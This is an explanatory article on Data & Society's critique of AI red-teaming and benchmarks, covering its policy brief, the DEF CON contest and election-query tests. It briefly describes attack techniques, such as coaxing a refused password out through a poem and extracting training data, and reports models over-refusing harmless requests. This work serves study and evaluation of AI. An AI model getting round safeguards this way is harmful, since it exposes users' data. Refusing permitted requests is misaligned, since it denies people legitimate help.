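# Data &amp; Society's critique of AI red-teaming and benchmarks

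## What is Data &amp; Society, and what are red-teaming and benchmarks?

Data & Society is a nonprofit research institute in New York that studies how data, automation and artificial intelligence (AI) affect people's lives. Since 2023 its researchers have written a series of publications on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make an AI system misbehave so that its developer can fix the faults. By then, governments and AI companies had begun to treat red-teaming as a main way to make AI safe. The institute's researchers think it is good at finding particular faults but cannot by itself establish that a system is safe, because much of AI's harm depends on who uses a system, on whom, and under what rules. They have also made a related but briefer argument about benchmarks, which are standard tests whose scores can be compared across AI models.

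### The institute and its partner

danah boyd, a Microsoft researcher known for her work on young people and social media (she writes her name in lower case), founded Data & Society in 2013 with a gift from Microsoft. The company made its final grant in 2017, according to Data & Society's *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023), while boyd kept the research post there that she had held since 2009. Other money arrived early. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society Is Off to a Great Start* reported $1.2 million in two grants from the MacArthur Foundation and named Gates, Omidyar and Ford as further backers.

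Most of the supporters listed in Data & Society's *Annual Report* for 2025 are still foundations. The list also includes the National Science Foundation, the US government's funder of basic research. No frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) is listed, though a university laboratory with IBM in its name is. The institute has vetted donors under a written policy since January 2020. Donors may remain anonymous to the public, but the institute must know who they are.

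The institute is independent of AI companies but does not claim to be neutral. It wants to shift power from the technology industry to communities, and its executive director, Janet Haven, calls the gap between the industry's power and the public's "the defining challenge of this moment". Red-teaming is one of many subjects its researchers study, mostly through fieldwork. In 2025 they also studied people who turn to chatbots for therapy, the effect of data centers on communities in Pennsylvania, and how AI is changing the work of fashion models. Their evidence about AI testing therefore consists mainly of interviews, observation and reading, with little measurement of models.

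Data & Society's partner in its work on red-teaming is the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a nonprofit that helps communities recognize, diagnose and manage vulnerabilities in AI. ARVA is also the home of the AI Vulnerability Database, according to *A red-teaming mindset brings curiosity to uncovering how best practices can go wrong*, Data & Society's introduction to a panel discussion of the two organizations' joint report. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, who helps lead ARVA, is an author of most of the texts on red-teaming. The joint report, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025), discloses that ARVA helped host one of the public events it examines, the August 2023 exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON. It also says that both organizations have a stake in getting governments to attend to the full range of AI harms. These facts don't discredit the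 research, but they mean that its authors were participants in the dispute they describe.

### Red-teaming, benchmarks and two words about context

*AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes red-teaming as a practice in which people interact with a system to make it produce unwanted results, and then look for fixes. These people have traditionally been security engineers inside a company. The practice is like a family asking a friend to try to break into their house before they go on holiday, then repairing the window he climbed through.

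Most red-teaming of generative AI, the kind of AI that produces new text, images or sound on request, follows four steps in Singh and colleagues' account:

1. An organizer assembles a group of critical thinkers.
2. The organizer gives them access to the system.
3. The group tries to find or draw out undesirable behavior.
4. Analysts use the evidence to correct the model and to test later ones.

For the third step, testers mostly rely on interactive prompting. A tester writes a request, reads the reply, and adjusts the next request accordingly. If a chatbot refuses to reveal a password, for instance, the tester may ask for a poem that contains it. A program can also do the prompting. People in the field often call the requests "attacks", which is confusing because some testers imitate criminals while others only want to know how a model behaves when an ordinary user asks something unexpected.

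A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is much like the written part of a driving test, where candidates answer questions from a common stock and are marked with the same answer key, so their scores can be compared. AI researchers have built benchmarks for knowledge, reasoning and much else, and Singh and colleagues cite BBQ, a hand-built set of questions that tests models for bias. In a benchmark, every model gets the same questions, whereas a red-teamer changes the questions as the exercise goes on. That flexibility is attractive because a generative model can give an almost unlimited number of outputs and nobody can predict what its users will type, so a fixed list of questions covers only a small part of what may happen.

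The word "sociotechnical" describes a technology together with the people, organizations and rules around it. Friedler and colleagues apply the word to concerns about AI, such as discrimination, that cannot be separated from the social setting in which people design and use the technology. For example, whether a hiring program leads to discrimination depends on its code and data, and also on what the employer does with its rankings, so an inspector who examined only the program could miss part of the cause.

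Deployment is the release of a system into real use, which can change the ways it might hurt someone. For example, an oven that passed every check in the manufacturer's test kitchen may go into a home where a toddler can reach the door. The change can be larger for AI, because one general-purpose model may be used in a homework helper, a bank's customer service and a welfare office.

### From war games to chatbots

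Red-teaming comes from military planning, where a team plays the enemy, or argues against its own side's plan, before the real enemy can expose the plan's weaknesses. Singh and colleagues trace the idea further back, to the devil's advocates of the Roman Catholic Church, and sideways to the "tiger teams" that tested the reliability of aerospace vehicles. Following the writer Micah Zenko, they sort the established methods into three families:

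- In alternative analysis, a person or team builds the best possible case for a different reading of the facts.
- In a simulation, participants act out an attack or a breakdown. One variant, the pre-mortem, starts from the assumption that the plan has already failed and asks the participants to explain why.
- In a vulnerability probe, testers collect evidence of how a real system fails under extreme or hostile conditions.

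Interactive prompting is a vulnerability probe. The other two kinds of work don't require access to a model, so a team can use them to question an organization's decisions as well as its software.

Computer security adopted red-teaming as hackers turned professional. In the 1980s the press and governments mostly portrayed hackers as criminals. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of L0pht, a hacker collective, to testify on the need for stronger security, and many hackers later took jobs as red-teamers. In the early 2010s Google, Facebook and others made it normal to pay outsiders a bounty for each flaw they reported.

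Security professionals still distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, a narrower exercise that measures the risk of an intruder exploiting a system's exposed parts. A red team looks at the whole organization, including its staff and procedures. One red-teamer, whom Singh and colleagues call Will, told them, "My job as a red-teamer was not to attack models." He saw his job as telling the client that it needed a risk assessment. By that standard, much of what AI companies call red-teaming is closer to penetration testing, and practitioners still argue about the name.

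AI red-teaming also has roots in social media moderation. Platforms could not, or would not, check everything that people posted, so they asked users to flag content such as harassment and hate speech, and paid low-cost contractors abroad to review posts. Protecting a platform came to involve judgments about speech as well as code. With generative AI, offensive text comes from the company's own model rather than from a user. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that this calls for a higher standard, since readers may take the output as the company's own voice.

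Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. Its members looked for security holes, as any red team would, and also for offensive or false content, which until then had usually been the business of staff working on "responsible AI". In 2020 a group of authors from companies, universities and nonprofits, led by OpenAI, proposed red-teaming as one way to check what developers claim about their systems. Three developers then published work of their own in 2022, all of it before ChatGPT came out that November:

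| Date | Developer | Who looked for the faults | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | Google DeepMind | A language model | Generated test cases that exposed another model's problematic behavior before release |
| April 2022 | OpenAI | Outside experts | Looked for bias, harassment, disinformation and explicit content in the image generator DALL·E 2 |
| August 2022 | Anthropic | Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online | Wrote prompts that drew harmful replies, and judged for themselves what counted as harmful |

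The three approaches have different weaknesses. An automated tester can try far more prompts than a person, but someone still has to define a bad answer for it. Experts know their own fields but may miss problems outside them. Anthropic's crowdworkers brought a wider range of judgments, but the meaning of "harmful" in the resulting dataset varied from one worker to the next. Who decides what counts as a failure was therefore an issue from the start, well before Data & Society's researchers made it central to their criticism.

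### Why policymakers took it up in 2023

ChatGPT's release made AI safety a public issue within months. Journalists and users posted strange or harmful replies from chatbots, and prominent researchers and executives signed statements that compared the risk from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. People who wanted action disagreed about what to do. Some wanted public oversight, others wanted civil rights enforcement or privacy law, and others wanted bans on certain uses. Red-teaming had supporters across these groups, and Friedler and colleagues observe that people saw it as a possible "unifying method".

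Red-teaming also seemed to fit the scale of the problem. In the Siegel Family Endowment interview *Ranjit Singh reflects on the possibilities and limits of red-teaming for AI accountability*, Data & Society's lead researcher on red-teaming said that governments wanted a method that could keep up with the huge number of conversations people have with AI models. Such a method has to identify bad replies and then measure how often they occur. He thinks red-teaming identifies them well and can help measure their frequency if testers repeat it consistently over time. It had also become easier to take part in, since anyone who can write a sentence can try to make a chatbot fail, while finding a flaw in ordinary software takes technical knowledge.

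Companies were already red-teaming their models. The White House announced in May 2023 that leading developers would open their models to public testing at DEF CON, and it then reached an agreement with seven AI companies. *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf, 2023) pointed out that red-teaming was the first accountability process mentioned in that agreement. In October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 made red-teaming part of federal policy. Developers could present the practice as proof of public responsibility, while regulators counted on it to prevent harm. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes this convergence with some suspicion, because the public knew very little about how the work was done.

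Vagueness probably helped as well, because a commitment that each side can interpret in its own way is easier to sign than a precise one. Singh told Siegel Family Endowment that there was no agreement on what a red-teaming requirement should entail, so a company could just say that it had done some red-teaming.

### The publications

The main texts from the institute and its researchers, in order of date, are these:

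- August 18, 2023: *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?*, an article in Tech Policy Press by Ranjit Singh, Borhane Blili-Hamelin and Jacob Metcalf. They wrote it the week after DEF CON and argue that red-teaming supports accountability only where law and enforcement are also in place.
- October 2023: *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, a policy brief by Sorelle Friedler, Singh, Blili-Hamelin, Metcalf and Brian J. Chen, with a grant from Omidyar Network. It sets out when red-teaming works and when it does not.
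- December 2023: *Scaling Up Mischief*, a paper by Metcalf and Singh on red-teaming and the distribution of governance, which the *Harvard Data Science Review* published.
- May 2024: a policy brief on sociotechnical expertise, which widens the subject from one testing method to the kinds of knowledge that AI governance needs.
- February 9, 2025: *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, the joint report with ARVA, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin, Carol Anderson, Emnet Tafesse, Briana Vecchione, Beth Duckles and Metcalf. It rests on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events, and proposes a broader form of red-teaming.
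- 2025: a toolkit for algorithmic impact assessments, which are documented studies of whom a system may affect and how. Meg Young led the project.

The research that began at DEF CON also led to *Experimental Publics*, a paper on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website. It draws on 28 interviews, and some of the people it quotes also appear in the 2025 report. The paper is more about political theory than testing. It asks whether companies want the public's help only to improve their products, or whether public testing can also become a form of democratic oversight.

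Data & Society has published work specifically on red-teaming, but its arguments about benchmarks are scattered through texts on other subjects. The 2025 report, for instance, brings up benchmarks when explaining why practitioners find generative models hard to evaluate.

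## Why can red-teaming not show on its own that a system is safe?

Data & Society published its policy brief on October 25, 2023, five days before President Biden issued his executive order on AI. Friedler and colleagues didn't oppose red-teaming, and they spent most of the brief advising when to rely on it and what to combine it with.

### The brief's conditions and recommendations

The brief has a list of four conditions under which red-teaming works and another of four under which it doesn't. The lists nearly mirror each other:

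| | It works when | It doesn't work when |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | Testers have a clear definition of the flaw, so everyone can agree when they have found one | The outcome is complex or contested, as with "fairness" |
| Openness | Outside groups have full access to the system, and the organizers disclose what they find | Outsiders can see neither the process nor the system |
| Purpose | It is one part of a broader assessment | An organization wants it as a seal of approval |
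| Follow-up | The people in charge have committed plans and resources to deal with the results | Nobody has the resources, commitment or plans to deal with them |

Friedler and colleagues want red-teaming to look for well-defined flaws, but they also value open exercises for finding "unknown unknowns", meaning failures that nobody thought to look for. A fixed list of flaws excludes such failures, and they criticize the DEF CON event on these grounds. The two aims are partly compatible, since everyone can agree in advance that a chatbot must not leak a credit card number, and a tester may still find a way to extract it that nobody had imagined. But they conflict when the harm itself is new, because it will not have an agreed definition.

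Four recommendations follow from the conditions:

1. Use red-teaming together with other tools, such as algorithmic impact assessments, external audits and public consultation.
2. Give outsiders transparent access to the system.
3. State openly what the exercise can and cannot assess.
4. Have the staff, resources and decision-making arrangements for fixing problems in place before the exercise starts.

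Friedler and colleagues offer all this as practical advice rather than a formal argument. Their reasons amount to five claims, some much stronger than others.

### A test can show that a flaw exists, not that none does

A tester who gets a chatbot to reveal a credit card number has proved that it can leak one, but failed attempts show only that those particular attempts didn't work. CSET (2025), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, made the same point in guidance that came out of a workshop with people from universities, government and industry. Singh, the brief's second author, told Siegel Family Endowment that there will always be more things that can go wrong than red-teamers can test.

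Red-teaming cannot prove that a system will never fail, but neither can any other kind of testing. No number of crash tests can prove that a car will never kill its driver, yet people still have good reason to value crash tests. On its own, then, this is a weak argument against red-teaming. In many fields, engineers and doctors ask for a limit on how often failure happens rather than proof that it is impossible, and the right kind of test can establish that limit.

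Suppose a company picks 3,000 requests at random from the real use of its chatbot, checks every reply, and finds nothing harmful. If the true share of harmful replies is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls below 5% when p is more than about 0.1%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. This is an example of the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after zero failures in n independent trials.

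Even with this perfect result, the chatbot could still cause a lot of harm. If people use it 10 million times, a failure rate of 0.1% means 10,000 harmful replies. The true number may be far lower, since 0.1% is only a ceiling, but the company can't know that from this check. To lower the ceiling to one in a million, it would need about 3 million replies without a failure. The calculation also counts all failures equally, although 10,000 rude replies are a much smaller problem than 10,000 wrong doses of medicine.

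Red-teaming results can also go out of date. CSET describes them as a snapshot of what may happen under specific conditions, because the model, its safeguards and the members of the red team can all change. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to keep repeating the red-teaming.

In practice, red-teaming rarely fails to find problems. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises that AI companies and others had made public, and testers had found problematic or risky behavior in every one. A developer therefore usually needs to know how often its system fails in real use and how badly.

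### Attack prompts are not a sample of ordinary use

The rule of three works only if the trials are independent and are drawn at random from real use. Red-team prompts meet neither condition. A red-teamer picks a prompt because it looks likely to cause trouble, then uses the reply to choose the next one. So 3,000 failed attacks don't show that the failure rate in real use is below 0.1%. A high success rate is equally hard to interpret. If half of all attacks work, ordinary users might run into the same failure every day or almost never.

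Using more prompts doesn't let red-teaming show on its own that a system is safe. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), a collection of case studies from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Google DeepMind used a language model as a tester to generate about 500,000 opening questions. The questions were all meant to find particular kinds of bad reply, so they don't represent what the public would ask.

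Human testers have their own biases. Feffer and colleagues found that some testers with limited time kept testing the same type of risk because it was an easy way to get harmful replies. In the crowdsourced exercises, people had about 30 to 50 minutes for each task, so they may not have tested risks that take longer to expose.

Many failures need no attacker, so a system that withstands expert attacks may still fail in ordinary use. One example in a later CSET survey of red-teaming tools is a user with no legal training who gets false legal advice from a chatbot, relies on it in court and has to pay a fine. A team that spent a month trying to extract instructions for a bomb would not come across that problem. Resistance to attack is reasonable evidence of safety in ordinary use where the ordinary failure is a milder version of the attack. For example, a chatbot that keeps a card number from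 a determined hacker will probably keep it from a customer who asks by mistake.

CSET uses a threat model to explain the difficulty. A threat model describes the system, the people who interact with it and the ways it may fail. A bank that fears burglars will give its red team lockpicks, while a bank that fears con artists will give its team files on the staff. Each team can do excellent work and still miss the danger the other was hired to find. Red-teaming software has the same problem because its designers build in their own assumptions about the threat. The survey covered 23 such tools and related resources, and CSET warns that a badly matched one can produce misleading results.

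Some red-teamers imitate ordinary users. Singh and colleagues noted that the DEF CON challenge allowed for harmless-looking prompts that might lead an everyday user into trouble. This makes the exercise more realistic, but the prompts still reflect what a tester thinks users do.

Singh says repeated red-teaming can help measure how often bad replies occur, which is true in a limited sense. If testers put the same prompts to each new version of a model, they can see whether it fails more or less often than the last one. This comparison is useful, but it gives the failure rate only for those prompts, not for the prompts the public writes. CSET suggests sharpening such comparisons by testing a model with and without its safeguards and by measuring how much the wording of successful attacks differs from one version to the next. To learn about ordinary use, it recommends a trial release to a small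 group of users.

Microsoft also separated red-teaming from measurement when it tested Bing Chat, its first product to use OpenAI's GPT-4. Weekly red-teaming sessions produced examples of problems, and other staff used these to build larger sets of tests that measured the problems at scale. Microsoft told the Frontier Model Forum that the sessions did not replace that measurement. But in all six of the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, red-teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

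### Some harms have no agreed pass mark

The argument so far has assumed that people agree on what counts as a failure. Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University call a risk "consentive" if people agree on its definition and its danger, so that a properly working system should not produce the content involved in any context. They call a risk "dissentive" if people may disagree about what it is or how serious it is.

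To see which kind researchers were testing for, they searched academic databases for papers on red-teaming and on jailbreaking, which means getting a model past its safeguards. They sorted the 104 papers they found like this:

| Risk studied | Examples | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Dissentive | Hate speech, violent images | 69 |
| Consentive | Leaks of private information, code for phishing | 19 |
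| Both | Hate speech together with leaks of personal data | 14 |
| Neither | Papers that leave the definition of a problem open at the start | 2 |

The methods varied widely too. People did the testing by hand in 20 papers and with help from AI models in 42. Another 14 used a procedure that repeatedly altered a prompt until something went wrong, and 28 attacked a particular part of a model, such as a step in its training. Feffer and colleagues found no agreed definition of red-teaming that covered all these methods.

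The sorting involves some judgment, and Feffer and colleagues describe the two categories as ends of a spectrum. They count instructions for making a bomb as a dissentive risk because related information is available on Wikipedia and some people may accept such a reply in some contexts. Many readers would disagree. Still, more than three times as many papers covered dissentive risks alone as consentive risks alone, so reclassifying a few wouldn't change the general pattern.

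Red-teaming can show whether a consentive failure has occurred, because the card number either appears in the reply or it doesn't. With a dissentive risk, two testers may disagree about whether a joke about religion is a failure, and further testing won't tell them who is right. Fairness is even harder to test. An employer might want a hiring program to select men and women at the same rate, or to predict job performance equally well for both. Sometimes no program can do both, so somebody has to choose between them before a tester can report a flaw.

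A company can avoid the problem by writing its own definition. If its policy says exactly which insults a chatbot must not produce, red-teamers can check for them, and the pass mark is clear again. The result shows how well the chatbot follows the policy, but not that the policy is good or that the people the insults target would have drawn the line in the same place. The brief's third recommendation is useful in practice because if a company publishes its definition, other people can at least argue with it.

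Automated scoring can hide the choice of what counts as an acceptable reply. More than half of the tools in CSET's survey used an AI model to make that judgment. The survey found no tool that explicitly supported human scoring, and no discussion in the tools' documentation of how reliable the AI scores were. When a team uses such a tool to test for a contested harm, the standard for passing may be whatever the scoring model happened to learn.

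The two groups draw different lessons from this difficulty. Feffer and colleagues think the field has spent too much effort on dissentive risks, and they worry that leaks and insecure code get less attention as a result. They also point to research in which models trained to avoid contested content refused harmless requests, including one about buying a can of Coke. Friedler and colleagues want contested harms to keep getting attention, but through other institutional means, including public consultation. A developer could follow both recommendations by using its red team mainly for consentive risks and settling its position on dissentive ones through a more open process.

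### Some harms arise outside the model

A chatbot's reply is only one cause of any harm that follows. CSET gives the example of a criminal who uses a language model to attack a computer network. How much the model helps depends on the criminal's existing skill, how he uses the model, and the network he attacks. Testers who have only the model may learn something about the first two, but they can't learn anything about the network.

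Anthropic has reasoned similarly about biological weapons. In 2023 it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts who examined whether its model could help someone cause harm. In its contribution to the Frontier Model Forum's collection, Anthropic noted that a single alarming reply is not enough for real-world harm, because the model would have to give precise and reliable information across many tasks.

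Data & Society's researchers are more concerned with everyday institutions. A welfare office might use a chatbot to write to claimants and close the phone line on which people used to challenge its decisions. Even if every letter were accurate and polite, no prompt would expose the loss of the phone line. Singh mentioned Virginia Eubanks's research on automated welfare services in the United States as an evaluation that does examine such problems. That research involves talking to people about how they live with these systems, which is not red-teaming.

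In their August 2023 article, Singh and colleagues assessed red-teaming against the five principles of the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. They argued that it serves only the first, safe and effective systems, and cannot satisfy the other four (protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human alternative). This goes slightly too far if it means that red-teaming contributes nothing to the other four. The organizers of the DEF CON event sorted their challenges by the same principles, and a tester who gets a model to call one group of people less valuable has found evidence relevant to discrimination. But that evidence concerns the model's words, and can't show whether a landlord who uses the model turns away Black tenants or whether a rejected applicant can reach a human being.

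Other problems appear only when many organizations are considered together. Feffer and colleagues mention "algorithmic monoculture", in which many organizations rely on the same system. If one employer's program wrongly rejects a candidate, she can apply elsewhere. If every employer uses that program, she may not find work at all, even though no single employer's use of the program looks much worse than before.

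Of the five claims, this one depends most on how broadly people define red-teaming. It is very strong against exercises in which testers see only a model, but weaker against tests of whole products, which developers were already running by 2023. More than 20 Microsoft specialists tested GPT-4 in its raw form, and more than 50 later tested Bing Chat with its safeguards in place and found new risks. Red-teaming also need not be limited to a chat window, as the wider remit of red teams in computer security shows.

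Even so, a developer usually has no authority to inspect the welfare office or the employer. Some harms also take much longer to develop than the hours or weeks that a red-teaming session lasts. Singh told Siegel Family Endowment that red-teaming evaluates a system at particular moments and does not cover how people experience harm as AI becomes part of daily life.

### A finding protects nobody unless someone acts on it

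The first four claims concern what a test can reveal. The fifth is about what happens afterwards, and it would apply even to a perfect test. CSET says that red-teaming only attempts to measure security and does not improve it. Finding flaws does not make a system safer if nobody is able to fix them.

None of the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined ended in a decision not to release the model. Developers proposed or made changes instead, but often published so little about them that outsiders couldn't tell whether the changes had dealt with the risks. In the published research, some academics had reported flaws to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but most of the flaws remained. In one exception, researchers told OpenAI that they had found a way to make ChatGPT reveal parts of its training data, and published their paper 90 days later. OpenAI changed the product and its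 terms of use, but only after the paper was published.

Feffer and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because doing so conflicts with its interests. An outside team may be more willing to recommend it but usually has no power to stop the release.

The six public cases are suggestive evidence at best. They show that a release can go ahead after a red team finds serious problems, but not how often developers ignore what they learn. Releasing a model after fixing its worst faults can be the right decision, and OpenAI reported that it had reduced the risk in many of the areas its outside experts identified in GPT-4, but that some risks remained. The cases are also a small and unusual group. All date from 2023 or earlier, and companies are unlikely to publicize every model they delay or abandon.

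Friedler and colleagues want a plan for fixing problems in place before testing begins. If the system is already in use, they also want a way for people to seek redress. CSET considers legal liability as another incentive, since a company that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to test carefully. But CSET also says that the harm from a model's output is hard to quantify, and that liability would not necessarily make companies more open about their tests.

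### Did anyone claim that red-teaming guarantees safety?

A skeptic could accept all five claims but question whether they needed making, since few experts say that red-teaming guarantees safety and the brief quotes nobody who does. Developers were saying much the same thing as Data & Society in the same month. In the Frontier Model Forum's collection, OpenAI wrote that its work with 41 outside experts on GPT-4 was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks", and Anthropic called red-teaming "more art than science". The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the voluntary commitments that companies made in July 2023. The companies recognized that weaknesses might remain "even after robust red-teaming" and promised to reward outsiders who reported them. Feffer and colleagues also found that developers had used other kinds of evaluation on every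 model in the six cases they studied.

Independent specialists had reached the same view. On October 24, 2023, the day before the brief came out, CSET published Jessica Ji's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?*. She wrote that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe and secure, and that red-teaming is a single phase in a broader process. The brief was therefore weak as a criticism of what experts believed, since they already accepted its point.

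Officials, however, used much stronger language. In its fact sheet *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the White House announced that developers of the most powerful models would have to share their red-team results with the government. It promised that this and a related notification rule would "ensure AI systems are safe, secure, and trustworthy" before companies released them. It also said that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would set standards for red-team testing "to ensure safety before public release". Some of the press repeated the promise, including Good Morning America, which reported that red-teaming tests "ensure that new products do not pose a major threat" to users or the public.

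The fact sheet was partly an advertisement, and it also listed measures on privacy, civil rights and consumer protection, so the White House was not relying on red-teaming alone. But it shows that the misunderstanding Friedler and colleagues warned about was present at the top of the US government within a week of their publishing. Companies had contributed to the misunderstanding through the July commitments, which described red-teaming as essential for "ensuring public confidence in AI", a different aim from finding faults.

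After reading public comments that NIST had collected on red-teaming, Feffer and colleagues reached the harsher conclusion that public talk of the practice did more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution. Even companies with experience of red-teaming had asked NIST for concrete guidance, which suggests that the practice was less settled than the order implied. Feffer and colleagues wrote that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much.

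In its 2025 guidance, CSET observed that people still often treat red-teaming as a guarantee when it is only an indicator. In CSET's example, a company that says it will red-team a model for safety may mean that it will try to find out how safe the model is, while its audience hears that the model will be safe afterwards. CSET doesn't say how many people make this mistake, so its evidence is specialists' impressions rather than a measurement. Some officials have been more careful. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, calls the practice one "foundational component" of a wider evaluation process.

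## What did Data &amp; Society find when it studied red-teaming?

Data & Society and ARVA spent a year and a half researching their joint report of February 2025. They found that the people who test AI disagreed about what red-teaming is, who should do it and when. Several, including some in the AI industry, also had doubts about the method, and these doubts closely matched the warnings in the 2023 policy brief.

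### How the researchers gathered their evidence

Singh and colleagues held semi-structured interviews with 26 people over Zoom, bringing a set of topics but following up on what each person said. They also attended three public events and surveyed the published research on testing generative AI. Nine interviewees worked in industry, and two more had experience of both industry and government. The rest were mostly academics, contracted testers and people who had taken part in public events, including three community college students who had been at DEF CON. Most interviewees appear under pseudonyms, and their employers' names are hidden.

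The team analyzed the transcripts with grounded theory, a method in which researchers build their themes from the material instead of starting with a hypothesis. One member labeled the passages in a transcript, the team discussed where their readings differed, and then a different member went through the transcript again. This guards against one person's misreading, but not against an outlook the whole team shares.

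A bigger limitation is that Singh and colleagues started with interviewees from their own networks and then asked them for more names. They acknowledge that the sample isn't statistically representative. Interviews like these can show that a practice or complaint exists and explain the reasoning behind it, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers sometimes write that "most practitioners" held a view without giving a count.

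All but one of the interviewees spoke between August and December 2023, before two of the three events took place. Their comments about public red-teaming are therefore mostly about DEF CON, and their comments about companies describe the first year or so after ChatGPT's release. Company practice may have changed a good deal since then.

The three events had little in common beyond people typing requests into AI models:

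| | DEF CON | AI Democracy Projects | Greenwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and date | Las Vegas, August 2023 | New York, January 2024 | Tulsa, Oklahoma, February 2024 |
| Who took part | 2,244 people at a hacker conference | More than 40 election officials, other experts and journalists | People from the community, many of them new to AI by one participant's account |
| What they did | Competed to make models fail at preset challenges | Rated answers to questions that voters might ask | Mixed red-teaming with practical uses, such as planning a business |
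| Main product | A public set of conversations | Error rates for five models | Education and discussion |

### DEF CON: eight models and 21 challenges

AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organized the DEF CON contest. They announced afterwards, in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, that contestants had tested models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. The contestants used a testing platform built by Scale AI.

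Each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 challenges, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, and the winners received an Nvidia graphics card. The challenges ranged from hacking to misinformation. The organizers scored the contest like "capture the flag", a computer security format in which players solve set problems to collect virtual flags.

The contestants held more than 17,000 conversations with the models over two and a half days, according to the organizers' transparency report, which OODA Loop quotes at length. People from Humane Intelligence, Cohere and Google wrote the report, and Cohere and Google had models in the contest. The writers said they had done their analysis independently, but they sent the report to their partners, including companies, for review before publication. The organizers also released a dataset of conversations, so outsiders don't have to rely entirely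 on their summary.

Contestants submitted 2,702 attempts for judging. ITPro Today reported that the judges accepted 76% of the attempts to get the chatbots to produce faulty math, 61% of those for false claims about geography, and 45% of those for false claims about the law. It was rather hard to trick the chatbots into breaking their own rules, but very easy to get them to make errors.

The percentages show how often judges agreed with contestants who claimed to have found a failure. A 76% success rate doesn't mean that the models got three-quarters of math questions wrong. Contestants made only about one submission for every six conversations, and they presumably submitted the ones they thought had worked. To learn how often a model fails at math, a tester would have to count the correct answers too.

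By setting challenges for 21 kinds of failure in advance, the organizers could check that the contest covered each one, explain the tasks to beginners and judge thousands of entries by common rules. But a contestant who noticed a completely new kind of failure had no challenge to enter it under, a drawback the policy brief had already criticized. She also had less than two and a half minutes per challenge, so time spent on her discovery would have hurt her chances of winning.

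A list can narrow testers' attention even when they don't have to follow it. Paras, an industry practitioner whose company had drawn him into red-teaming, told Singh and colleagues that he liked having a list of ten things to check. But he had also seen testers who were allowed to look further "lean back on that list" and report more examples of the same problems.

AI Village tried a different design in August 2024. Its *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* described the first contest as a search for single examples of bad behavior and asked for proper evaluations this time. *To Err is AI* (2024) reports that 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. To earn a cash bounty, a hacker had to show that the model's public documentation needed more information about its purpose, abilities or dangers. A flaw could therefore count even if nobody had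 anticipated it. CSET (2024) found this event "less flashy and more procedural" than the first.

The open design takes more work to run, because a panel has to judge each report on its merits instead of checking it against a known challenge. The 2024 event also had less than a quarter as many participants, though not necessarily because of the new format. The 2023 design might still suit an organizer who wants to teach thousands of people how chatbots fail, but something closer to the 2024 design is better for discovering new failures.

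### Asking election officials instead of hackers

The AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration between the news outlet Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study, had the much narrower goal of testing how AI models would answer voters' questions. In January 2024 they gathered state and local election officials, journalists, and experts in AI and elections at Columbia University. The organizers had built software that put the same question to five models and let the testers compare the answers. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* lists the models as Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral.

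These were ordinary questions, such as where to find the nearest polling place. One tester asked whether a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas. GPT-4's answer was yes, but Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* explains that Texas is one of 21 states that ban campaign clothing at polling places. Nobody had tried to trick the model, and a voter who believed the answer could have had trouble at the polling place.

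The testers rated each answer for accuracy, bias, completeness and harm. They judged more than half of the 130 answers inaccurate and 40% harmful. Gemini, Mixtral and Llama 2 were the least accurate, with error rates above 60%. GPT-4 was the least likely to give a harmful answer, while Gemini and Llama 2 gave harmful answers to at least half of the questions, Quartz reported. Harm included interfering with a person's access to their rights. An Associated Press journalist who watched the session reported, in an account carried by PBS, that the harmful answers included outdated information that could limit voting rights.

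The ranking of the models is weaker evidence than the overall result. If each model answered the same number of questions, it gave only 26 answers. Even if the questions were a random sample, a 60% error rate in 26 answers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. A different set of questions could easily have changed the ranking, but would have been much less likely to turn an overall failure rate of more than half into a good result.

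There are two other reasons for caution. The organizers wrote the questions themselves, so nobody knows how closely they matched what voters were asking. The testers used the organizers' software instead of the companies' own chatbot apps, which can add instructions, filters or web searches that change an answer. A developer could fairly object that the results apply to its model rather than its finished product, but that objection would not help a business that had built its own election helper on the same model.

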